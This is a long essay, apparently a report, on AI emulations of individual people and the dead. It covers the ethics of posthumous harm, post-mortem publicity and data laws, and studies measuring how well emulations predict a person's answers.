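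A narrower law could avoid most of these problems by regulating the product regardless of the opinions it expresses. It would require permission to offer the public a chatbot that answers in the first person as a named, real individual, with exceptions for satire, scholarship and clearly labelled history. A court could tell from the product's name and instructions whether the rule applied, without deciding what Joan really thought. Biographies and third-person discussion would not need permission. In states with a right of publicity, paid services already need permission to use someone's name commercially, so the law would mainly add coverage of free services that attract a large audience.

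A replica law would still not cover the unnamed essay-marking model, and it is probably the wrong way to stop it. Nobody mistakes the model's output for Joan's, so her complaint is about what the company did with her record. A rule about using personal data, like the GDPR's, deals with that more directly, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise her in the result.

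## Whether the dead can be wronged and who may act for them

The GDPR would give Joan Pritchard some control over a model of her judgement, but only while she was alive. After her death, a builder could argue that a rule made for her benefit no longer benefits anyone. Her daughter and former pupils may have complaints of their own. Philosophers have long debated whether Joan still has one, and the law on this varies between legal systems.

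### The missing subject

The argument that Joan can't be wronged goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his reasoning. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes such experiences. Being dead is not an experience and causes none, because a person and her death never exist at the same time. So being dead isn't bad for her. The same reasoning applies to an emulation that someone switches on ten years after Joan's death, since nothing it says can cause her pain.

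*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) separates two assumptions that could support this conclusion. One is that an event can be bad for a person only if it affects her experience. Many philosophers reject this because of cases like Thomas Nagel's, in which a man's friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. He seems worse off even if he never finds out.

The other assumption is that something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if she exists at that time. This is harder to reject. Nagel's man exists while his friends are mocking him, but Joan no longer exists when the emulation speaks. Heathwood calls this the Problem of the Missing Subject. The assumption still allows the cause of a harm to fall outside the victim's life. A company that dumps toxic waste can harm a child born two years later, because the child exists when the harm occurs.

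### Pitcher and Feinberg's reply

In 1984, the philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both replied that the victim is the person who was once alive. Hauskeller (2017) explains in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* that Pitcher thought an event harms someone when it goes against one of her more important desires or interests. People have interests in what happens after they die, so later events can defeat those interests. Pitcher imagined that the philosopher George Berkeley had a son who was bound to die young from an inherited condition. This would be a misfortune for Berkeley even if he died first and never learned of it. The son's death would make it true that Berkeley had been the father of a son who was going to die young all along.

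*The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes Feinberg's comparison of such interests to the debts and claims of an estate, some of which outlast their owner. According to *The vulnerability of the dead*, this view holds that the harm begins when the living person acquires the interest, although nobody can know about it until later.

Hauskeller objects that this requires the future to change the past. If it is not yet settled during Joan's life that someone will misuse her name, the later misuse would have to harm her in the past. If it is already settled, the future is fixed. Heathwood thinks this objection can be answered. Suppose Mia lights a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes another in five years, today's cigarette will turn out not to have been her last, but the later one won't have caused anything to happen today. Likewise, later events can determine whether a desire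 about the future is fulfilled or frustrated without causing anything to happen earlier.

Hauskeller also raises a more troubling objection. Suppose a fire destroys an author's masterpiece after her death, someone finds a copy two centuries later, and eventually everyone forgets it again. If Pitcher is right, how well her life went depends on each of these events, so nobody could ever finish assessing it.

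Hauskeller concludes that people can wrong the dead without harming them. Harming someone, like kicking them, requires them to be there, but wronging them, like remembering or slandering them, does not. If Joan's daughter promised never to make an emulation and then made one, she would wrong her mother by breaking the promise. Some philosophers deny this. Heathwood notes that anyone who thinks a person must exist to suffer harm may think the same about having her rights violated. Still, a theory that finds nothing wrong with breaking a deathbed promise needs a strong defense. People can owe Joan something without being able to affect how she fares, so the question of permission doesn't depend on whether her life went worse.

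### An emulation that reverses a commitment

Suppose Joan was a pacifist for fifty years and refused to let army recruiters speak to her classes. After she dies, a company builds an emulation of her for a recruitment campaign. The emulation tells her former pupils that she was wrong and that young people should enlist.

An Epicurean can object that this deceives the pupils and distresses Joan's daughter, but not that it does anything to Joan. On Pitcher's view, Joan has a complaint of her own, because she cared deeply that nobody should use her name for recruitment, and the campaign makes it true that, while she was alive, someone was going to. Many philosophers doubt that desires remote from a person's own life affect her welfare. In Derek Parfit's example, a man hopes that a sick stranger will recover, but his own life is no better if the stranger does. Joan's hope for an end to war might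 be similarly remote, but her wish not to become a recruiter is about her own life.

The case is harder if the builder is trying to be accurate. Suppose the emulation is given news from the years after Joan's death and predicts that she would have supported a particular war. Living people change their minds, and others needn't honour the views they have dropped. Heathwood discusses Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at fifty, nobody owes him the ride. Perhaps the boy wanted it only on condition that he would still want it then. Wishes about one's own funeral can't depend on that condition, because no one still has them when the funeral takes place.

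Joan may have wanted people to remember her as a pacifist whatever happened, or only to represent her views truthfully. An accurate prediction that she would have changed her mind would defeat the first wish but perhaps not the second. Without instructions from her, it seems safer to treat the commitments she died with as hers, because she never changed her mind and the software's prediction is only a guess.

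Pitcher's view gives an odd result when the commitment is evil. The Heinrich Himmler chatbot that expressed regret for the Holocaust also reversed his deepest commitment, so if defeating a strong desire is always a harm, the chatbot harmed Himmler. *The vulnerability of the dead* raises a similar problem with Braun, an imaginary father who brings up his children to be lifelong Nazis, and leaves open whether their loyalty after his death is good for him. Some defenders of posthumous harm avoid the result by excluding desires for things not worth wanting. On their view, the objection to the Himmler chatbot concerns his victims and the pupils it misinforms, not anything owed to Himmler.

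It is also unclear how long such duties last. *Speaking of the Dead* argues that if the victim is the person who was once alive, time makes no difference, so slandering Cleopatra is as bad as slandering Diana, Princess of Wales. *The vulnerability of the dead* allows that the duties may weaken somewhat over time, since King Priam would probably have cared less about Troy falling a century after his death than soon after it. On either view, a classroom emulation of a historical figure could wrong that person even though no relative is left to complain.

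### Digital remains

In *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), Öhman and Floridi argue that personal data is more than property because it is part of what makes someone a person. On this view, the data left after death is an "informational corpse". Museums already have rules for displaying bodies that no one clearly owns. The International Council of Museums' code requires them to respect the dignity of human remains, whether or not the dead can know about it.

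By analogy, a company should not use a dead person's data solely for profit, even if it owns the data and the relatives don't mind. Öhman and Floridi worry that a successful chatbot service will offer whichever version of the dead person appeals most to customers. They also expect companies to keep updating their chatbots, so within five years of a death the chatbot may be very different from the one the person signed up for.

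Öhman and Floridi propose three minimum requirements. Companies should tell people how their data may appear after death, keep each bot reasonably close to the one its subject signed up for, and let users upload only their own data. If Joan had approved an emulation, the second requirement would prevent the company from turning it into a recruiter. The third would rule out an emulation her daughter made from the letters, because they explicitly exclude bots of dead relatives and friends. Their argument from dignity therefore has much the same result as the strict view of consent.

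The comparison with a corpse doesn't solve the problem of the missing subject, though. As *Speaking of the Dead* points out, even people who think that abusing a body wrongs the dead usually mean that it wrongs the person, not the body. So they still need an argument like Pitcher's. The comparison also fits Joan's letters much better than the emulation's replies, which a model wrote and which were never part of her. The museum code does cover replicas of exhibits, which are closer to the replies, but unlike the emulation, a plaster cast of a skull doesn't give advice.

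In *Ghosts in the machine*, Patrick Stokes (2012), a philosopher at Deakin University, uses the Facebook profiles of dead users to distinguish persons from selves. Roughly, a self is the point of view that ends at death, while a person is also someone whom others know and can go on knowing. This is why, he writes, the dead "live on as objects of duty and yet completely cease to exist". In *Digital Souls*, Stokes (2021) argues for a moral duty towards the digital dead and warns that chatbots expose them to new kinds of abuse.

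Deakin University's *Online artefacts of the dead should not be deleted* (2023) reports that he would treat some digital assets as remains instead of property. He thinks whoever decides what happens to them should follow what the dead would have wanted, not what suits the living. He says making chatbots from someone's old messages is "almost exploiting the dead".

But if a person partly survives in a profile, she may also partly survive in a good emulation. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* considers whether a replica could extend someone's personhood without being that person. If it could, a duty to preserve the dead might require Joan's daughter to keep the emulation running, which isn't what Stokes wants. He could reply that a profile contains what Joan did, whereas an emulation adds things she never did. That seems right, but it means the original record is what deserves protection,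 and protecting every record is impractical. Öhman and Floridi cite an estimate that the number of dead people's Facebook profiles grows by about 1.7 million a year in the United States alone. Someone has to pay to store them or decide which ones to delete.

### From Lugosi to AB 1836

American law has mostly avoided these questions by treating a dead person's identity as property. Bela Lugosi, who played Count Dracula in Universal's 1931 film, died in 1956. Universal later licensed his likeness in the role for merchandise, and his widow and son sued. They won at trial, but in 1979 the California Supreme Court ruled against them 4–3. It held that the right to exploit his name and likeness was personal to Lugosi and ended when he died. Chief Justice Rose Bird, dissenting, would have let heirs hold the right for fifty years after the person's death.

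California's legislature soon sided with heirs. A statute in force since 1985, now section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, created a right that lasts seventy years after death (fifty until a 1999 amendment). It covers the name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness of anyone whose identity had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. The subject can leave the right to anyone by will, trust or contract. Otherwise it passes to the spouse, children and grandchildren, or to the parents if there are none. People who together hold more than half of the right can enforce it, but they can't recover damages for uses before they registered their claim with the state. If Joan had died in California, her daughter would probably have no claim, because Joan's identity had no commercial value.

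The statute mainly concerned merchandise and advertising and largely exempted films, books and other entertainment. AB 1836, in force since 1 January 2025, narrowed that exemption. Right holders can now claim at least $10,000 from anyone who, without their consent, makes or distributes a digital replica of a covered dead person's voice or likeness in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording. AB 1836 has exceptions for news, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and most biographical portrayals. Like the laws for the living, it doesn't cover text-only emulations.

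### New York, Europe and China

New York had no post-mortem right until section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law took effect in May 2021. The right lasts forty years and applies only to people who died after the law took effect while living permanently in the state. It protects people whose identities have commercial value from unauthorised use in advertising and on products, and separately protects actors, singers, dancers and musicians from digital replicas. The replica rule originally applied only to uses that the public was likely to think were authorised, and a clear disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. New York strengthened the requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025.

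*From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives the dead any rights. Recital 27 of the GDPR leaves the matter to each member state. France lets people leave instructions about keeping, deleting or sharing their data after death. Without instructions, heirs can obtain the information they need to settle the estate and can have accounts closed. Spain lets relatives and heirs ask for access, correction or deletion unless the dead person prohibited it, but heirs can always get information about the estate's assets.

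Italy's rule is broader. It lets people exercise a dead person's data rights if they have an interest of their own, act as the dead person's agent, or have family reasons that deserve protection. In 2021, a Milan court relied on this rule to order Apple to help the parents of a young chef recover his cloud data, which they wanted partly so they could collect his recipes in his memory. The rule also lets people forbid, in writing, such access to their online accounts. These national rules mainly decide who controls the record. They would help an heir who wants a builder to delete Joan's letters, but they could also help one who wants the data to build an emulation.

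China protects the dead person's dignity more directly. Article 994 of its Civil Code lets the spouse, children and parents of a dead person, famous or not, sue over violations of that person's name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If none of them is alive, other close relatives can sue. In March 2024, the father of the singer Qiao Renliang, who died in 2016, demanded the removal of AI videos in which his son appeared to speak to fans. Article 994 fits his complaint, which was not about lost royalties.

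| Law | What it protects | How long | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344.1 | Commercially valuable name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | 70 years | Whoever holds more than half of the right |
| New York, section 50-f | Commercially valuable identities, and performers against replicas | 40 years | Whoever holds more than half of the right |
| France | Instructions about personal data | No fixed term | A person named by the subject, or the heirs |
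| Italy | Data rights, subject to a written prohibition | No fixed term | Agents, relatives with good reasons, and others with an interest |
| Spain | Access, correction and deletion, subject to a prohibition | No fixed term | Relatives, heirs, and people named by the subject |
| China, Article 994 | Name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy and remains | While close relatives survive | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives |

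### The George Carlin special

The comedian George Carlin died in 2008. On 9 January 2024, the podcast Dudesy, hosted by Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. It used an imitation of his voice to tell jokes about events since his death. A narrator, presented as an AI, said at the start that listeners would hear an impression based on all of Carlin's material, not Carlin himself. His daughter Kelly objected publicly.

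Carlin's estate sued on 25 January in a federal court in Los Angeles, alleging copyright infringement and a violation of section 3344.1. The copyright claim relied on the show's own statement that it had made the special by training software on decades of Carlin's routines. A spokeswoman for Sasso then said that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole special. If so, the claim about training would be much weaker, but the estate could still object to the use of Carlin's voice. The voice mattered more than who had written the words, as it did in the video of Christopher Pelkey.

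The publicity claim also had a weakness, because in early 2024 the California statute still exempted most entertainment. If software produced the voice, Carlin's estate would have a better claim today under AB 1836, and the disclaimer at the start of the special wouldn't defeat it. The makers could still argue that the special was satire, but a court might find that hard to accept because the special mocked mass shootings and reality television and used Carlin mainly to deliver the jokes.

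The parties settled in April 2024, before any court reached these questions. The podcast's makers agreed to remove the special permanently and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. The estate got what it wanted without having to prove that Carlin would have hated the special. But if the estate had licensed the same special for a fee, Kelly Carlin could not have used section 3344.1 to stop it merely by proving that her father would have refused.

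### Income and wishes

Suppose Joan had been famous enough for the California statute to cover her, and her heirs licensed the emulation that recruits for the army. Nobody would have a claim based on her fifty years of pacifism, because the heirs hold the right and they agreed. If a stranger made the same emulation without a licence, the heirs could stop it, even if their only reason was that they hoped to sell one. The heirs could also sell the right to a company that never knew Joan and has no duty to her.

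The available compensation has the same bias because it depends largely on lost income and the violator's profits. A court can therefore value a missing royalty much more easily than a use that betrayed the dead person's convictions. Taxes may add pressure to sell. The US government can tax an inheritable right as part of the estate, and in 2021 Michael Jackson's estate and the tax authority were still in court over the value of his image at his death. An heir who owes tax on a name may have to license it to pay the bill. The NO FAKES Act would add another reason to license, since heirs would have to show recent public use to keep the right beyond ten years.

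Cunneen and colleagues describe an older version of the problem. In the early nineteenth century, when anatomists bought stolen corpses, a Dublin professor told his students that they could not be punished by law for taking only a body, but that they could be hanged if they also took a stocking, which, unlike the body, was property.

Property rights can serve a dead person's wishes if the person leaves the right to someone trusted, with conditions, as Robin Williams did. But this works best for people with valuable names and good legal advice, and it depends on the chosen holder's loyalty. Article 994 doesn't require a valuable name, but it relies on relatives to sue, and they are unlikely to do so over an emulation they made themselves. The written prohibitions in Spain and Italy come closer to protecting the subject's own decision because relatives cannot simply overrule them. However,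 these prohibitions cover access to data, not what an emulation may say.

A right designed to protect people's wishes would cover Joan whether or not she was famous. She could name someone to enforce her refusal, even against her own family, and that person could not sell the right or share in any licence fees. The right would probably need a time limit, even if *Speaking of the Dead* is correct that the wrong doesn't fade, because eventually nobody who knew her would be left to say what she would have refused.

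## How well an emulation predicts what the person would say

Whoever speaks for Joan Pritchard after her death has to judge what she would have wanted, and an emulation of her can always supply an answer. How much weight to give that answer depends partly on the emulation's fidelity, meaning how closely its output matches what she would have said. Researchers have tested fidelity mainly by emulating living people and comparing the emulations' questionnaire answers with the people's own. The headline results range from 85% accuracy to a correlation of almost zero, and much of the difference comes from how the studies score the answers.

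### Three ways to keep score

The simplest measure is raw agreement. Suppose Joan is alive and answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and her emulation answers the same questions without access to her answers. If 69 of its answers match hers, its raw agreement is 69%.

People don't always give the same answers twice, though. If Joan takes the same questionnaire two weeks later, she might repeat only 81 of her 100 answers, because she has changed her mind, misread a question or never had a firm view. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the emulation's 69 matches by her 81, which gives 0.85. The emulation reproduced her first answers 85% as often as she did. It still got 31 questions wrong, and those aren't necessarily the ones she answered differently the second time.

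An emulation can score higher than 1.0. Suppose Joan has a usual answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it nine times in ten. Two of her questionnaires would agree on about 82% of the questions, because she would give her usual answer both times on 81% and the other answer both times on 1%. An emulation that always gave her usual answer would match either questionnaire on about 90% of the questions, so it would score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

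Person-level correlation measures whether the predictions distinguish one person from another. Suppose five retired teachers rate their trust in the government from 1 to 7, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One program predicts 3 for all of them. Another predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The first program is off by 1.2 points on average and the second by 2, so the first is more accurate. But the second puts the teachers in the right order, and its correlation is 1, the highest possible. The first program's predictions never vary, so researchers usually count its correlation as 0.

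The first program scores well without any information about the individual, and a program can do the same on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that 70% of people choose the most common answer to a typical question. A program that always gives the most common answer will match the average person on 70% of the questions. If people repeat 81% of their own answers, its normalised accuracy is 0.86 (70% divided by 81%). This program gives the same answers for everyone. It would presumably do badly on people whose answers are very unusual, but surveys contain too few of them to lower its average much. A high accuracy score therefore means little unless the researchers also report what this program would have scored on the same questions.

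### The 85% figure

Park, Zou and colleagues published the best-known result in November 2024, in the first version of their interview study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. After the two-hour interviews, the 1,052 participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. OpenAI's GPT-4o imitated each participant using their interview transcript.

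The emulations matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The commonly quoted 85% is the first figure divided by the second, or normalised accuracy. Random guessing would have matched about 27% of the answers. When the model received only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology, normalised accuracy was 0.71, and a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better, at 0.70. With the four demographic facts alone, the model matched about 58% of the answers, so the interview added about 11 percentage points, or roughly 20 of the 177 questions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing emulations, treats this gap as the best available estimate of how much an interview adds to a demographic stereotype.

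A fairly short interview would have captured much of that gain. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, normalised accuracy fell only to 0.79. That was still slightly better than the 0.76 they got for 100 participants when they replaced the interview with each person's own answers to other parts of the questionnaires. Letting people talk freely about their lives seems to be an efficient way to learn about them.

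The interviews helped less with predicting behaviour. In the economic games, where participants chose how much money to share or risk, emulations built from interviews made errors about as large as those built from demographics alone. Four of the five experimental effects replicated in the participants, and the same four replicated in the emulations. The sizes of the effects in the two groups correlated at 0.98, but this overstates the match because one experiment, with a far larger effect than the other four, largely determines the correlation. Emulations built from demographics alone reached 0.93. In three of the four successful replications, the emulated effect was three to nine times too large.

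Critics worried that the interviews might have covered the survey questions directly. In a later revision, Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of survey items and interview questions, and removed 27 items with identical or nearly identical wording to see whether they explained the result. They also checked whether their participants were unusually inconsistent, since dividing by a low consistency score would have inflated the emulations' scores. On 108 of the 131 questions they could compare, people were more consistent over two weeks than earlier research had found over two years, as one would expect over a shorter period.

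### Digital twins in nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test on different people. They used Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. For each person, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, with that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

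Their accuracy measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833.

| What the predictions used | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
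| The model and answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about a person improved accuracy by 0.002 compared with 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. They improved the correlation more, but it was still low at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. A straight-line prediction with that correlation can explain about 4% of the variation (0.197 squared).

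Correlation can rise with little change in accuracy. When the twins predicted people's ratings of how little control they felt they had, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The predictions ranked people much better by how little control they felt, but were hardly any closer to each person's actual rating.

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people. First, the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of its own subject. Second, the twins stereotyped their subjects. Their answers were even closer to those of a model given only the demographic facts, so a twin of Joan would sound more like a typical retired teacher than Joan does.

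The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues had found a similar problem, although using interviews instead of demographics reduced the gap in raw agreement between the best- and worst-predicted political groups from 12.4 percentage points to 7.9.

The fourth distortion is ideological. Compared with their subjects' answers, the twins' answers more often described people as fair and trustworthy, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and less concern about employers using algorithms to choose staff. A bereaved relative might easily mistake these agreeable opinions for generosity in the person who died.

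Finally, the twins were more rational and knowledgeable than their subjects. On questions with objectively correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge where their subjects did not. They also showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with the preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the published result in training.

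Correlations were lower still on political questions and on questions where people want to make a good impression. A family is likely to ask an emulation many questions of both kinds. Changing the model didn't help much. GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off did best, with a correlation of 0.232, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why a richer profile adds so little

These correlations might be low because people answer inconsistently, and nobody can predict an answer that changes at random. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into parts.

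Suppose people rate school uniforms from 0 to 100, and the average is 60. Joan answers 85, which is 25 points above average. If her ratings would average 80 over many answers, 20 of those points are stable and 5 are noise that changes from day to day. If she also rates nearly everything 3 points higher than other people do, the other 17 stable points are specific to uniforms.

Because Twin-2K-500 asked people some of the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation around the average answers was noise. Noise accounted for 38.8%, a general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4%, and the remaining 54.8% was stable and specific to the question. The twins recovered about a tenth of this stable part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model didn't have, recovered 58% of it.

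A profile can help predict the answer to a specific question only if it contains something related to that question, which helps explain why longer profiles are often disappointing. Knowing that Joan is conscientious, good at arithmetic and careful with money is little help in predicting her answer to a question about uniforms. In the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, the model's predictions explained 0.10% of the variation around the average when it had no personal information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. The digital twins did far better on ten questions about support for policies, where political ideology is relevant, than on 29 questions about other subjects.

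The language model may also have missed useful information in the records. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to the same records, and it explained 9.00% of the variation in Peng and colleagues' studies, about twice as much as the language model did. The formula had an advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to the same question, but the result still shows that the records contained more useful information than the model extracted.

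Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its spread of opinions much more realistic, raising it from 63% to 93% of the human variation. But the fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of what was specific to each person and question, and it often attributed unusual answers to the wrong people.

Ahn and colleagues also tested a baseline that most earlier work had left out: predicting that each participant would give the average of the other participants' answers to the same question. This baseline was more accurate than the language model in all four data sets they examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The Twin-2K-500 paper had reported that its twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this figure, they got 89.0% for the twins and 92.6% for the average answer.

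The twins did contain some information about their subjects. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between participants, the 4.44% fell to almost zero. The baseline also has the advantage of using many other people's answers to the same question, which a family would not have. For example, nobody has surveyed the public on whether Joan Pritchard's house should be sold. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a high accuracy score, but her daughter could not use the baseline in place of an emulation.

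Ahn and colleagues used data sets of questionnaires and demographic profiles, so their results also leave open how well an emulation built from an interview would do. It might predict a person's answers better than the average answer does, since interviews predicted survey answers better than questionnaires did in Park and colleagues' 2024 study. But that study mainly compared interviews with demographics and short profiles, so it doesn't settle whether interviews would beat the average answer.

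### Replacing human participants

Survey companies hope that digital twins will let them question fewer people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how many participants twins could replace without making a study's result less precise. They examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using predictions by GPT-4.1-mini.

One experiment tested framing, which is whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people. But among people who had seen the same wording, the correlation between the twins and their subjects was 0.003, so the twins gave no indication of whom the wording would affect. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028.

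The highest correlation was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Under ideal conditions, a correlation of that size could reduce the number of participants needed by at most 6.7%. Wang and colleagues then simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of the people they needed. At the experiments' actual sizes, the twins never made up for the missing 10% in 500 attempts at each experiment.

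They also tested emulation on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, a subject that should suit it better because a person's party is obviously relevant. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222, up from 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini. The newer Llama model also improved on the older one, from 0.017 to 0.111, but the newer Qwen model was slightly worse. Even with favourable assumptions, emulation reduced the number of participants needed by at most 6.9%.

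These correlations may already be out of date, because today's best models are considerably stronger than those in most of these studies. But models have improved much faster at writing and reasoning than at telling one survey participant from another, and even a better model can only make better guesses about information that isn't in the record. Wang and colleagues report that a later version of Park and colleagues' study found normalised accuracy of 86% for emulations given both interviews and surveys and 74% for those given only demographics, which is very close to the original result.

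### Why the headline figures differ

| Headline figure | What it measures | Score with less personal information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, from interviews | Exact matches, divided by people's own consistency | 0.71 with four demographic facts |
| 0.748, from 500 questions | Closeness on the answer scale | 0.734 with none |
| 89.0%, from 500 questions | Closeness, divided by people's own consistency | 92.6% for the average answer |
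| 0.197, from 500 questions | Correlation across people on each question | 0.080 with none |
| 0.028, from 500 questions | Correlation among people in the same experimental condition | 0 for a prediction that never varies |

These results are compatible. An emulation can have high accuracy because most of Joan's answers are ordinary and it matches those, yet still have a low correlation because it is poor at identifying her unusual answers.

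The accuracy figures also aren't comparable with each other. Random guessing scored 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' studies, which gave partial credit for near misses, but matched only 27% of answers in Park and colleagues' study, which gave none.

Park and colleagues also reported some high correlations, including 0.78 for personality. Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across one person's answers to different questions, whereas their own were calculated across different people's answers to one question. If most people rate themselves as more agreeable than anxious, a program that predicts this for everybody will get a good correlation for each person, even though its predictions can't show whether Joan is more anxious than her sister.

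The questions also differed. A language model's training data probably includes a lot about how Americans answer the General Social Survey, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote many of their questions for their study. Park and colleagues haven't released their interview transcripts, for good privacy reasons, so other researchers can't easily find out how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the interviews.

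For an emulation of a particular person, the correlations are usually more informative. Joan's daughter wants to know what her mother thought on questions where other people might have disagreed with her. She doesn't need an emulation to learn that Joan loved her family and disliked being cheated. A pollster who wants only the national average may reasonably care more about the other figures.

### Whether people can tell the difference

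Some researchers test fidelity by asking people to distinguish the real person's answers from the emulation's. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser showed judges Daniel Dennett's answer to each of ten questions alongside four from their emulation of him, and asked them to identify his. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports 425 participants, including 25 experts on Dennett's work. The experts chose correctly 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, according to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023). Ordinary participants did no better than chance.

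Specialists mistook a GPT-3 answer for Dennett's half the time, which is impressive for a model from 2020, but they had four machine answers to choose from on every question. On average, they chose each machine answer about 12% of the time, so they were roughly four times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as any one of the model's. The test also didn't require the model's answers to agree with Dennett's views, so an expert could choose one that sounded right but contradicted what Dennett had written.

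Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, fine-tuned small models on individuals' private chat messages and added a system for retrieving memories. Judges who knew the person held a conversation and decided whether the other party was human. They accepted the best fine-tuned model as the real person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best prompted model. One of the models was small enough to run on a good home computer, which is worrying for anyone whose old messages are held by a stranger.

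*Who are you?* introduced a stricter test, the Personal Imitation Game, in November 2026. It is stricter because the judge talks to the real person and an impersonator at the same time. They type for up to ten minutes about an unlikely problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions that would give the answer away. In 30 rounds between friends, with no AI involved, the judge identified the real person 17 times, which is not clearly better than chance.

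The researchers then built an emulation of the lead author using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2,400-word autobiography, a personality test, notes on his writing style and 434,085 messages to and from other people. In 10 rounds against a friend pretending to be the author, judges chose the emulation 7 times. In 20 rounds against the author, they chose the author 13 times. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and with so few rounds, the true rate at which friends can pick him out could be from about 43% to 82%. The study also covers only one man, and all the judges were his male friends.

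The judges' explanations are more useful than the scores. In the all-human games, judges mostly relied on word choice, spelling, emoji habits, and how organised and outgoing someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. Judges often spotted the emulation because it overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One judge called the other player incompetent and became suspicious when the player didn't object, because the author would have.

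### Passing as someone and predicting them

A judge in these games compares a reply with an idea of the subject, whereas a prediction test compares it with what the subject actually said. A reply can easily convince the judge and still be wrong. Suppose Joan's daughter asks the emulation whether to sell the house. It makes a joke about the boiler, calls her by a childhood nickname and advises her to keep the house. She may be certain that her mother would have said the same, even if Joan had told her solicitor that she wanted it sold. A plain list of Joan's decisions would have given the right answer, though nobody would have mistaken it for Joan.

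*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing both at once, because it compares a model's replies with ones that people really wrote. The test uses Chinese social media posts, Telegram messages and dialogue from novels. In one version, the model reads someone's earlier writing and then picks their real reply from four options. GPT-5 got 71% right, compared with 25% for guessing. On a smaller set, it scored 60% and the majority vote of human judges scored 66%.

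In another version, the model had to write the reply itself. GPT-5 then rated how closely each reply matched the real one in opinion, logic and style, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5's own replies averaged only 2.13, even though GPT-5 was also the judge. An emulation has to produce a person's reply, which is much harder than recognising it. The low score means that the replies usually differed from what the person chose to say. They may still have been convincing, since a person could respond to the same message in several ways.

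Making an emulation sound more like a person may not make it better at predicting their opinions, and the reverse may also be true. *Who are you?* describes an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which also used a volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning was better at capturing how the volunteer chatted, while methods that retrieved past messages did better on opinions and preferences. None of the methods fooled people who knew the volunteer, though they did far better with strangers. A company selling a griefbot has a reason to concentrate on style, because customers can judge style at once but may never find out whether an opinion was wrong.

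*Identity from the Outside* notes that Park and colleagues did not measure whether an emulation could pass as the person in conversation with people close to that person, or how it held up over a long period. An emulation might predict Joan's questionnaire answers well and still be unrecognisable to her sister. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that the emulation shares the value behind the answer.

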